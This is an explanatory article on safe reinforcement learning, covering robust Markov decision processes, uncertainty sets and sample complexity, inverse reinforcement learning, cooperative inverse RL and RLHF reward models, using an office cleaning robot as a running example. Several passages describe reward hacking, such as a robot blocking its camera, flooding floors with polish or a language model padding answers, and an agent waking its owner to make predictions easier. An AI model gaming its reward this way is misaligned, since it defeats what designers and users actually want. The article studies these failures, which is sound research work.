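# Value alignment, safe exploration and distributional robustness in reinforcement learning

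## Reinforcement learning, exploration and changes in distribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or software program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the people who build the agent decide what that number measures. They may leave out something they care about. The agent may also break things while still learning, or learn to do well in one setting and then fail in another.

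Each of these problems has its own research literature. *Value alignment* concerns how well an agent's behaviour fits the true objective, which is what designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Safe exploration* is learning by trial and error while keeping harm during learning within a stated limit. *Distributional robustness* is good performance under every probability distribution in a stated set, not only the one the designers estimated. The three subjects overlap because wrong objectives and dangerous experiments often both become apparent when an agent faces situations unlike those in which it was trained or evaluated.

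### An office, a robot and a reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its subject with an imaginary robot that cleans up messes in an office using ordinary cleaning tools. This example is enough to introduce the basic concepts.

The office's *state* at any moment includes where the robot is, where the dirt is, and whether the vase on the side table is upright. The robot takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or wiping. The office then enters a new state and the robot receives a reward, perhaps one point for each mess removed. The standard model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after action a in state s. The *policy* is the robot's rule for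 choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in s.

Learning aims at a high expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot has time for only one of two jobs. Wiping a coffee ring earns 1 point at the next step, while fetching the mop and cleaning a muddy corridor earns 2 points five steps after that. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, so the robot should fetch the mop. With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.66, so the robot should wipe the coffee ring. Designers therefore make a judgment about what matters even when they choose the discount factor, and they can get it wrong.

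The robot is also limited to camera images and cannot observe the state itself. A designer who cannot measure cleanliness directly may reward the robot for seeing no mess. This is a *proxy reward*, a training reward that differs from the true objective. The robot can earn the full reward in a dirty office by blocking its camera, which is a case of *reward hacking*.

### Why the robot has to try things

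At first, the robot does not know how its actions affect the office. If it always repeated the first mopping stroke that worked, it would never find a faster one. So every learning agent must sometimes take actions that look worse than the best one it knows, because it may learn something useful from them.

Common exploration methods are crude. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent usually takes its best-known action but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. Another method, R-max, treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as highly rewarding until experience corrects the estimate. Neither method checks for danger, so a robot that uses either one to experiment with mopping strategies may eventually try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

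In a video game, such an experiment may lose the agent some points. A physical agent can destroy itself or get into a state it cannot get out of. Amodei and colleagues point out that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random actions, since an agent that follows a bad plan over many steps may do more damage than one that makes isolated mistakes. They also think that very little prior knowledge is enough to avoid much of the danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

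Engineers often supply that knowledge by hand. For instance, a helicopter that is learning to fly can have a fixed routine that takes over near the ground and makes it climb. This works when the designers can list the possible disasters beforehand. For an agent that runs a power grid, the list would be very long, and nobody could be confident that it was complete.

### What can differ between training and use

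Exploration is dangerous because the agent does not yet have data on what its actions will do. It can lack such data again after training, when it encounters something new. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*, a difference between the probability distribution of the training examples, p₀, and that of the conditions of use, p*. Amodei and colleagues want a model under p* to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second ability is rare. They describe speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and then transcribed noisy ones incorrectly with high confidence.

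Once an agent acts, its inputs are not the only thing that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide one step of interaction into five components: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its chosen action is carried out, how the environment changes in response, and how the reward is produced. They count something as a shift only if at least one of these components changes. They also distinguish changes between training and deployment, usually discussed as out-of-distribution generalization, from changes while the agent is operating, usually called non-stationarity. Both can occur together.

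Value alignment needs a somewhat different list because it also has to deal with learned rewards and the people they are learned from. Any of four differences can make the cleaning robot fail.

The situations a robot encounters can change after training even if its actions still have the same effects. For example, a cleaning robot trained in empty offices is moved to one where people keep pets. It has never seen a pet, and it washes one with soap, as it would a floor.

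The same action can have a different effect when the environment or the robot changes. If someone waxes the corridor overnight, the robot could issue the same command from the same spot as yesterday, but slide and knock over the vase. A worn wheel that turns less than the motor command specifies would cause similar trouble, though the change would be in the robot rather than its surroundings.

**The inputs to the reward model.** Suppose the designers train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is. They show people photographs of floors cleaned by an early, clumsy version of the robot, and people prefer the shinier ones. As the robot improves against this model, it learns that a thick flood of polish produces more shine than any floor in the photographs, and its score keeps rising. The office and the people are the same, but the robot's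 new behaviour gives the reward model inputs unlike the data on which it was accurate.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's outputs. In a language model, for example, the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then writes ever longer and less useful answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the same shift step by step, as training moves the policy further from the initial outputs that the reward model learned from. Wibowo and colleagues would not automatically count this as a shift in the environment, since ordinary learning can change an agent's behaviour without any change in the world. That distinction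 is reasonable in a taxonomy, but a test suite built only around changes in the environment could miss the change in the policy's outputs altogether.

**Whose preferences count.** The staff who rated the photographs liked bare floors, so when a firm of architects moves in and leaves cardboard models standing about, the robot throws them out. The robot can also fail without a change of tenants. If nine raters in ten want everything cleared away, a model that always predicts "clear it away" is right 90 percent of the time but always wrong about the tenth person. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that high accuracy on held-out preference data can coexist with systematic failure for a minority of raters. Even one person's preferences can be hard to model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which more than 100 participants at a conference in Singapore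 helped to draft, describes human preferences as changeable, dependent on context and sometimes self-contradictory.

These differences call for different remedies. One standard correction, for example, assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that only the distribution of inputs x changes, while the right answer y to any given input stays the same: p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x). The designers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). If carpeted rooms made up 2 percent of training and will make up 40 percent of use, each carpeted example counts twenty times. The method needs overlap between the inputs in training and those in use. When an input is rare in training, the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted examples, and when it never occurred, as with the pets, there is no example to weight.

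The flood of polish fits the assumption fairly well, because people would have disliked that floor all along and the designers just never asked them. The architects' case does not, because the same photograph now deserves a different judgement, which only new ratings can supply. The waxed corridor also violates the assumption, unless the robot's description of the state includes wax. Amodei and colleagues call the assumption very strong and untestable. Its untestability worries them more, because a system that relies on it can fail without warning.

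An algorithm's success under one kind of change is poor evidence that it will succeed under another. Wibowo and colleagues tested three widely used learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) in small grid environments, changing one component at a time. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed, and none was best under every change. Grid environments are very different from offices, but even a small counterexample can disprove a general claim. Wibowo and colleagues also mapped a selection of earlier studies, none of which had tested a change in what the agent observes or in how its actions are carried out.

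### Two ways of dividing the field

Amodei and colleagues sorted safety problems by where in the design process something went wrong, using a cleaning robot as an example. In the first class, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because the objective doesn't mention vases, or shut its eyes so that it sees no mess. In the second, the designer can evaluate the right objective, but not often. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and put aside a stray cellphone, but asking the staff about every object would take all day, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers. In the third, the objective is correct but the agent still decides badly because it has too little data, poorly chosen data or a model too simple for the task. This class includes both safe exploration and distribution shift, because a robot with perfect beliefs about the world would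 avoid both kinds of mistake. It would not stick a wet mop in an electrical outlet while exploring, and it would know when a strategy learned in an office is dangerous on a factory floor.

A later scheme divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the page of a 2019 ICLR workshop, credits it to Ortega and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018. Specification defines the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand perturbations, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during operation. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) lists the topics under each heading. These headings correspond roughly to those of the earlier scheme.

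| Topic | Amodei and colleagues | Later scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, reward hacking | Wrong objective | Specification |
| Learning what people prefer | Mostly under objectives too costly to check | Specification |
| Safe exploration | Failure of the learning process | Robustness |
| Distribution shift | Failure of the learning process | Robustness |
| Interpretability | A related problem, outside the main list | Assurance |

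Others have adopted the later scheme. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses it to explain AI safety to non-specialists. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, used it to classify and count publications up to 2019. They found that interpretability contributed most to the field's growth, and that value alignment and safe exploration were small but fast-growing topics. They acknowledge that such counts depend heavily on the search terms.

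### Where the borders leak

Safe exploration is a robustness problem only if someone has already specified what counts as harm. That is easy when the danger is a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. But throwing away a cardboard model is harmful only because an architect wanted it, and a robot cannot keep such losses within a limit until it has learned something about what architects want. Even *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which classes safe exploration under robustness, gives the exploring agent its distance from danger directly.

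The robot could ask a person before each doubtful experiment. Amodei and colleagues found that this leads back to the problem of objectives that are hard to evaluate, because the agent may try too many things, or act too fast, for a person to judge. The agent would also have to work out which experiments are risky enough to mention, which requires much of the knowledge it is exploring to get. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) sets no border for exploration and treats safe exploration as taking fewer harmful actions while learning human values from feedback.

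Specification problems can also involve robustness. Preference learning counts as specification, but it produces a trained network that, like any other, can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that a learned reward function with many input dimensions may take absurdly high values along one of them. According to Krakovna, the panels at the 2019 workshop made a similar point, that an agent gaming its reward resembles an attacker searching for inputs that fool a classifier. Robustness methods can therefore help with specification. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the weighting method for covariate shift to the reward model, retraining it as the policy changes, and reports significantly better results than baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method corrects for this shift but not for other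 problems with the objective.

An agent's objective can cause distributional shift. Krakovna summarises a workshop paper by Krueger and colleagues on agents with an incentive to change the distribution of their own tasks. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, which would make the prediction easier. A designer who assumes that the agent cannot influence p* would not look for this behaviour.

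Current definitions do little to separate alignment from robustness. *The Singapore Consensus* gives a working definition of alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", and calls a system robust when it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances. By these definitions, robustness looks like alignment that holds as circumstances change. But a method for robust performance needs some measure of performance, and a robot that throws away cardboard models in every office, on every floor surface and with any wheel is robust by the measure it was given, even if people wanted the models kept. The workshop panels also cautioned that solutions to near-term problems may not be general enough for value alignment. To cover both problems, one account of robustness would have to treat uncertainty about what people want in the same way as uncertainty about pets, wax and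 worn wheels, as a range of possibilities to guard against. The designers would also have to be able to specify that range.

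## Distributional robustness and worst-case planning

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach the kitchen by two routes. The shortcut past the side table earns 10 points if the vase stays up and loses 100 if it falls. The route through the hall always earns 3. The vase fell in 5 of 100 trial crossings, so the designers estimate the probability of a fall as 0.05. On that estimate, the shortcut has an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, and a robot that maximises expected return will take it.

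Five falls are not much evidence, so the designers may be willing to say only that the true probability, q, lies between 0 and 0.10. The short cut's mean is 10 − 110q, so it could be anywhere from −1 to 10. The interval for q is an *ambiguity set*, the set of distributions, models or reward functions that a robust method protects against. A distributionally robust method ranks actions by their worst mean over the set. The short cut scores −1 and the hall scores 3, so the robot takes the hall.

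### Worst-case value and regret

Besides worst-case value, a planner can use the set to measure a policy's *regret*, which is how far its expected return falls short of the best policy's in the same situation. If q is 0.10, a robot that takes the short cut gets −1 when it could have had 3, a regret of 4. If q is 0, a robot that goes round gets 3 when it could have had 10, a regret of 7.

| | Mean if q = 0 | Mean if q = 0.10 | Worst mean | Greatest regret |
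|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 10 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Hall | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

With the same payoffs and the same set, a designer who wants to minimise the greatest regret therefore picks the short cut. If the robot may choose at random, it can reduce its greatest expected regret further by taking the short cut with probability 7/11, which keeps expected regret to about 2.5 at both ends of the interval. Randomising does not improve worst-case value, because any chance of taking the short cut lowers the guarantee below 3.

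Regret has an advantage over worst-case value when the set includes a model in which every option does badly. Suppose it includes a power cut, during which both routes yield −100. Both routes then have a worst mean of −100, so they tie on worst-case value. Regret during the power cut is zero for both, so comparing them by regret depends only on the other models. Some methods that train agents on adversarially chosen environments use regret for this reason.

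But if the robot minimizes its greatest regret, adding an option it does not choose can change its choice between the others. Suppose the robot can also stop to wrap the vase in a blanket, which is worth 7 points if q is 0.10 and −5 if the vase was never in danger. The greatest regrets are now 8 for the short cut, 7 for the hall and 15 for the blanket, so the robot switches from the short cut to the hall. If it chose by worst-case value, it would take the hall with or without the blanket option.

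### Planning with a set of models

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) extended worst-case value from single choices to sequences of choices. Full journal versions of both appeared in 2005. Both papers start from the problem that engineers plan as if transition probabilities estimated from data were exact, although small errors in the estimates can badly degrade the plan.

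A *robust Markov decision process* has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary one, but a set 𝒫 of transition models in place of a single model P. The aim is the policy with the best worst-case return:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[G | π, P]

In an ordinary problem, the Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted mean value of the state that follows. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum over the next-state distributions that the set allows for that state and action:

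V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

At the side table, the minimum is at q = 0.10, and the maximum is then over −1 and 3. To solve the equation for a whole office, a program starts with any guess for V, such as zero everywhere, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the results as the new guess. Each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value, so the guesses converge on the answer. Iyengar proved that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can achieve the best guarantee.

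For many sets of distributions, a mathematical duality reduces the search for the minimum over the whole set to a search over one number. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that "robustness can be added at practically no extra computing cost". If the set is a list of K scenarios, the work grows by a factor of K.

Nilim and El Ghaoui also proved that, with discounted costs and no time limit, a policy that uses its whole history can guarantee no better result than one that ignores it. In the office example, if q is really 0.10, each test crossing loses 4 points on average, and the robot learns only that it should have gone round. A planner that considers only the worst case therefore never crosses to find out whether q is lower. A planner that minimizes regret has a reason to test, because always going round could lose it 7 points on each of many trips.

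### The assumption of rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation holds only if the worst case can be found separately for each state and action. Iyengar calls this condition *rectangularity* and describes it as a kind of independence. If an imaginary adversary picks the transition probabilities, its choice at one state and action does not limit its later choices.

Real uncertainties are often linked. Suppose there are two side tables but only one vase, which the evening staff leave on either table. The two fall probabilities then add up to 0.10. A trip that squeezes past both tables averages 20 − 110 × 0.10 = 9 points, while avoiding both earns 6. A rectangular set cannot represent this link, so it allows a fall probability of 0.10 at both tables at once. Squeezing past both then scores −2 in the worst case, so the robot avoids them even though squeezing past would earn more on average.

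Dropping the independence assumption makes the problem much harder to compute. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard for general ambiguity sets, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It lists several compromises. One type of set keeps states independent but lets the probabilities for different actions in a state depend on each other. Another makes every transition depend on a few shared uncertain factors, such as whether someone has waxed the floor. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) studies how the step-by-step game against an adversary relates to static formulations.

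### When robustness is the same as risk aversion

A designer could also make the robot cautious without doubting the estimate at all. *Conditional value at risk* is the average of the worst outcomes, for some chosen fraction of them. For the worst half of crossings, all the falls count (probability 0.05) and successes fill the remaining 0.45:

(0.05 × (−100) + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = −1

This is the same −1 as before because averaging only the worst half of outcomes amounts to doubling the probability of the bad ones. In general, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes equals the lowest mean among all distributions that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. With α = 1/2, the probability of a fall can be anything up to 0.10, which is the designers' interval.

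The two motives for caution still differ. Iyengar follows a convention in which *uncertainty* means randomness with known probabilities and *ambiguity* means that the probabilities themselves are unknown. More data reduces ambiguity. If the designers established that q is exactly 0.05, the robust robot would take the short cut, since 4.5 is greater than 3, but the risk-averse robot would still go round.

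Robust and risk-averse planning also differ when the trip is repeated. Over 100 trips by the short cut, the robust calculation assumes a fall probability of 0.10 every time and gives a total of −100. If q is known to be 0.05, good and bad trips largely cancel out, and the worst half of the possible totals averages about 260. A risk-averse planner gets the robust answer only if it applies its risk measure at each step rather than to the total.

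### The shape of the set and the outcomes it leaves out

An interval is enough when there are two outcomes. With more outcomes, designers usually consider every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the estimate p̂, and they have to choose how to measure that distance.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so the radius is the maximum probability that may move from some outcomes to others. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)), uses the ratio of the new probability to the old one to measure how strongly p reweights the estimate p̂.

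*Wasserstein distance* also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as the least work needed to turn one pile of sand into another, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. They apply it to distributions over whole transition models, but it also works for distributions over next states.

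All three can reproduce the designers' worst case of q = 0.10, but they differ in how they handle an outcome that nobody has yet seen. Suppose the robot could tip the whole table into the water cooler and flood the office, which scores −1,000 points. This never happened in the trials, so its estimated probability is 0. For the Wasserstein set, suppose the designers set the distance between the two ordinary outcomes to 1 and the distance from either of them to a flood to 5.

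| Set | Radius at which q can reach 0.10 | Worst mean without the flood | Worst mean with the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | −1 | −46 |
| Kullback-Leibler | about 0.021 | −1 | −1 |
| Wasserstein | 0.05 | −1 | −5.6 |

Under total variation, the flood's probability can rise to the full 0.05, as if a flood were as likely as a fall. Under Wasserstein distance, it can rise only to 0.01, because moving probability that far uses up the radius faster. In the Kullback-Leibler set, it must stay at 0, because if p̂(s′) is 0 and p(s′) is not, the ratio in the formula is infinite, and so is the distance.

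A set that only reweights observed outcomes cannot include an outcome whose estimated probability is zero. This is the *support problem*, and a larger radius does not fix it. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability, the worst case puts all the probability on the worst next state that has a positive estimated probability. In the office example, this happens at a radius of about 3. The robot then plans as if a fall were certain but still gives a flood zero probability. If a flood happened once in 1,000 crossings, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in 100 trials.

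Nilim and El Ghaoui also describe two partial remedies. The first is to reverse the order of the two distributions in the divergence. An outcome with an estimate of 0 then adds nothing to the distance directly, and a radius of 0.03 lets the flood have a probability of almost 0.03. The second is to include prior information, which in effect adds imaginary observations to the real counts, so that no listed outcome starts at zero. Both remedies require somebody to have thought of the flood and put it on the list. None of these sets would have helped the robot that had never seen a pet, because its description of the office had no state with a pet in it.

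### How large the set should be

The set of possible distributions may leave out the true one if it is too small, but makes the robot useless if it is too large. Iyengar proposed building the set as a statistical confidence region, so that it contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) likewise derives a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

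For two outcomes and 95 percent confidence, Iyengar's approximation gives a Kullback-Leibler radius of 3.84/(2n) after n trials. With 5 falls in 100 crossings, this radius allows q to be as high as about 0.098, close to the designers' guess of 0.10. The short cut becomes the robust choice only when the upper limit on q drops below 7/110, or about 0.064.

After 1,000 crossings with the same fall rate, the limit is still just above that, and the short cut's worst mean is about 2.95. After 2,000 crossings, the limit is about 0.06 and the worst mean is 3.4, so the robot switches to the better route. Until then, its caution lowers its score by an average of 1.5 points a trip. At a fall rate of 0.05, those 2,000 crossings also break about 100 vases, unless the robot can practice in a simulator.

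Robust plans can become even more cautious when many estimates are uncertain at once. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue against giving each transition probability its own interval, because the worst case then sets the probabilities to their worst values all at once, a combination that may be far less likely than any one of those values. Derman and Mannor likewise attribute much of the difficulty of robust planning to finding an uncertainty set that protects without being too conservative.

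Designers can soften the worst case by using what they know about how often each model applies. Suppose a fall has probability 0.10 on days when the floor is waxed and 0.03 on other days, and records show that the floor is waxed on at most 40 percent of days. The worst mean is then 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 6.7 = 3.62, and the robot takes the short cut. Xu and colleagues call this version, which uses a set of distributions over models, *distributionally robust*, and say it tends to give less conservative policies. Others, including Wang and colleagues, use the same name for a set of next-state distributions.

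Derman and Mannor propose an approach that needs less computation. They show that the worst-case value over their Wasserstein set is at least the average value over the estimated models minus a penalty proportional to the set's radius, which shrinks as data accumulates. In its simplest form, though, the penalty is the same for every policy, so the bound gives a guarantee for the policy without changing which policy looks best.

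A confidence region also protects only against sampling error, because it assumes that the trials took place under the conditions of use. If someone waxes the corridor after the trials, the fall probability could be 0.30, and 2,000 crossings on a dry floor would only have made the designers more confident in the wrong interval. To guard against distribution shift, they have to widen the set by an amount they cannot determine from the old data. Uncertainty about the objective raises the same problem. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) remarks that adding uncertain rewards to the framework is straightforward, and robust preference learning uses sets of reward functions, but the designers still have to choose which reward functions to include.

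### How much data robustness needs

A robust learner has to estimate the centre of its uncertainty set from samples. *Sample complexity* is the number of samples it needs before its policy's worst-case value is, with high probability, within ε of the best possible. Most results assume a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning with S states and A actions needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

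One might expect robustness always to cost extra. Shi and colleagues found that it depends on the shape of the set. With total variation and radius σ, the requirement is

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²)

and they proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. This is never more than the ordinary requirement. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.05, it is a fifth as much. Roughly speaking, a total-variation set can always send some probability to the worst state, so rewards far in the future matter less, much as if the designers had chosen a lower discount factor. This does not mean that a robust policy gets more out of the same data. The learner is solving a different problem, one in which a wide set can make many policies look almost equally bad.

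Shi and colleagues found the opposite for sets based on the *chi-square divergence*, which averages the squared relative changes in probability. At a radius of about 1, solving the robust problem takes 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as solving the ordinary one, which is 100 times as many when γ = 0.99.

Kullback-Leibler sets took longer to understand. Some early upper bounds contained a factor of e^(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Wang and colleagues lowered the upper bound and gave lower bounds for every radius. When the radius is very small, their method needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms. At the office's radius of 0.021, with γ = 0.99 and a smallest probability of 0.05, their rates imply that it needs between 2 and 14 times as much data as ordinary learning. A total-variation set with the same worst mean of −1 needs a fifth as much data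 as ordinary learning.

Rare events account for part of the number of samples needed. For moderately large Kullback-Leibler sets, one of Wang and colleagues' lower bounds grows in proportion to 1/p_min. The set can multiply the weight of a rare bad outcome, so a small error in its estimated probability becomes a large error in the worst-case value. Once the radius exceeds log(1/p_min), the worst-case value no longer depends on the exact probabilities. The learner then needs about SA/p_min samples, enough to see each possible outcome at least once, and greater accuracy doesn't require more.

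*ORVIT* (2025) works without a simulator, so the agent has to collect its data by acting. For chi-square sets, the number of samples it needs grows linearly with the radius, consistent with earlier results that relied on a simulator. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) replaces discounted return with long-run average reward and finds the best possible rates for total-variation sets. It leaves other distances and learning without a simulator as open problems. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives finite-sample guarantees for average reward, under a condition called weak communication. Broadly, this means that the agent can always return to any state that matters in the long run. The condition can fail when damage is irreversible, such as when a robot breaks the only vase.

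None of these sample bounds accounts for the harm done while collecting the samples. A fall in a simulator does no harm, but an agent that learns by acting, as in *ORVIT*, falls in the real office. A guarantee about its final policy doesn't limit how many times it falls while learning.

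## Learning an objective from people and then optimising it

Robust planning protects a robot against wrong beliefs about the office, but somebody still has to supply the reward. If designers cannot write down the true objective, the robot can learn it from people. Optimising the learned objective can then turn a small error in it into a large error in behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe value alignment as giving an autonomous system values such that its actions help to maximise value for the people around it. For a reinforcement learner, expected return can express this. Let R be the true reward and μ(s, a) the policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s. Up to a constant factor, the policy's true value is

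J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

and the agent is well aligned when its regret under R is small, whatever reward the designers used in training. The same policy can be well aligned in one office and badly aligned in another, because μ depends on the office.

Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, who have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine has no such desires, so its misalignment comes entirely from missing information, since designers who knew the correct reward could program it in. That is true only if training reliably produces an agent that pursues its training reward.

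### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. In Ng and Russell's 2000 formulation, an algorithm receives measurements of an actor's behaviour over time and must determine which reward function the actor is optimising. The formulation assumes that the behaviour is optimal, or nearly so.

Suppose the robot watches a human cleaner choosing between the same routes to the kitchen as before. She always takes the hall, which earns 3 points, instead of the short cut, which earns 10 unless the vase falls (probability 0.05). If she loses L points when the vase falls, her choice implies that 9.5 − 0.05L is less than 3, so L is more than 130. A loss of 131 explains her behaviour as well as a loss of 13,000. Her behaviour also fits a reward for walking through halls, with vases worth nothing, or a reward of zero for everything, which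 makes every route optimal.

Watching her make the same choice again doesn't help, because the candidate rewards lead to different actions only when the choice is new. The gap in the robot's knowledge therefore does no harm until the office changes. Suppose someone pushes the table against the wall, so that the vase falls once in 1,000 crossings. If L = 131, the short cut is now worth about 9.9 points and the robot should take it. If L = 13,000, it is worth about −3 and the robot should still go round.

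Algorithms therefore need a further rule for choosing among rewards. Some early algorithms used a maximum-margin rule, which roughly means choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. Bayesian algorithms start from a prior over rewards and often treat the person as "noisily expert", someone who takes better actions more often but not always. These rules add assumptions about the person that can be wrong. For example, if the cleaner has never noticed the short cut, the robot will conclude that she cares about the vase.

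### Letting the person teach

A robot that copies the desires it infers from people would learn to want coffee for itself after watching them in the morning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving the robot a fixed objective, the person's reward, which it gets better at serving as it learns more. They also object that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she were acting alone. A person who simply makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it poorly, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot boils dry.

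"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a two-player game of the same name between a person and a robot. A parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot has only a prior distribution over it. At each step, both see the state and act, and each sees the other's action. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the person has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn.

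In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is 0.53. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. A robot that takes this as expert behaviour learns only that θ is above 0.5, and if its prior was uniform it makes 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.06 points, but the robot infers that θ is close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

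Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert demonstration is, in general, not the best way to teach, even when the robot expects a demonstration. They also prove that an optimal robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ, which makes the game exponentially easier to solve than is usual for cooperative games with private information, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves larger games about cooking, in which the person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would suggest the wrong recipe. According to the paper, solving high-dimensional, continuous problems is still far off.

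The game also assumes one person with a fixed θ that she knows. If preferences change with context and contradict each other, as the Singapore Consensus holds, there may be no such θ to find. If the robot's prior gives the true θ zero probability, the robot cannot learn it from any amount of teaching. Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to a reward written by a designer, treating it as evidence about the true objective.

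### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Language model developers mostly use a simpler source of information. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The *Bradley-Terry model* connects these choices to scores. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/β))

where β sets how noisy the choices are. With rewards of 2 and 1 and β = 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With β = 2 it falls to 0.62. Training adjusts a network's scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing.

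In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole answer can count as a single action.

### Small average error, large regret

Suppose 1 percent of the photographs used to train the robot's reward model show floors flooded with polish, and true scores range from 0 to 1. The model scores the other 99 percent correctly, but it gives flooded floors a 1 when people would give them a 0. Its average error is 0.01, and a test on held-out photographs from the same collection will find the same small error.

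If the best ordinary floor scores 0.9, a robot that maximises the predicted score floods every floor, because a flooded floor has a predicted score of 1. The true score of a flooded floor is 0, so the robot's regret is 0.9. The model's average error on the floors the robot now produces is 1.

The error grew a hundredfold because the policy visits flooded floors 100 times as often as they appear in the photographs. This factor of 100 is a density ratio. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that researchers who train policies on fixed datasets use density ratios to control how errors carry over from the data to an optimised policy. The average error under the policy is at most the largest ratio times the average error on the data, which here is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

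A learned objective can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on rare behaviours. For any average error δ above zero, it can be wrong by 1 on a region that holds a fraction δ of the data. If every behaviour open to the robot makes up at least a fraction p of the data, no single error can exceed δ/p, so regret cannot exceed 2δ/p. But if the rarest behaviour is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 this way requires an average error below 0.00000005. Most answers a language model could write are far rarer than that, so they would require an even smaller error.

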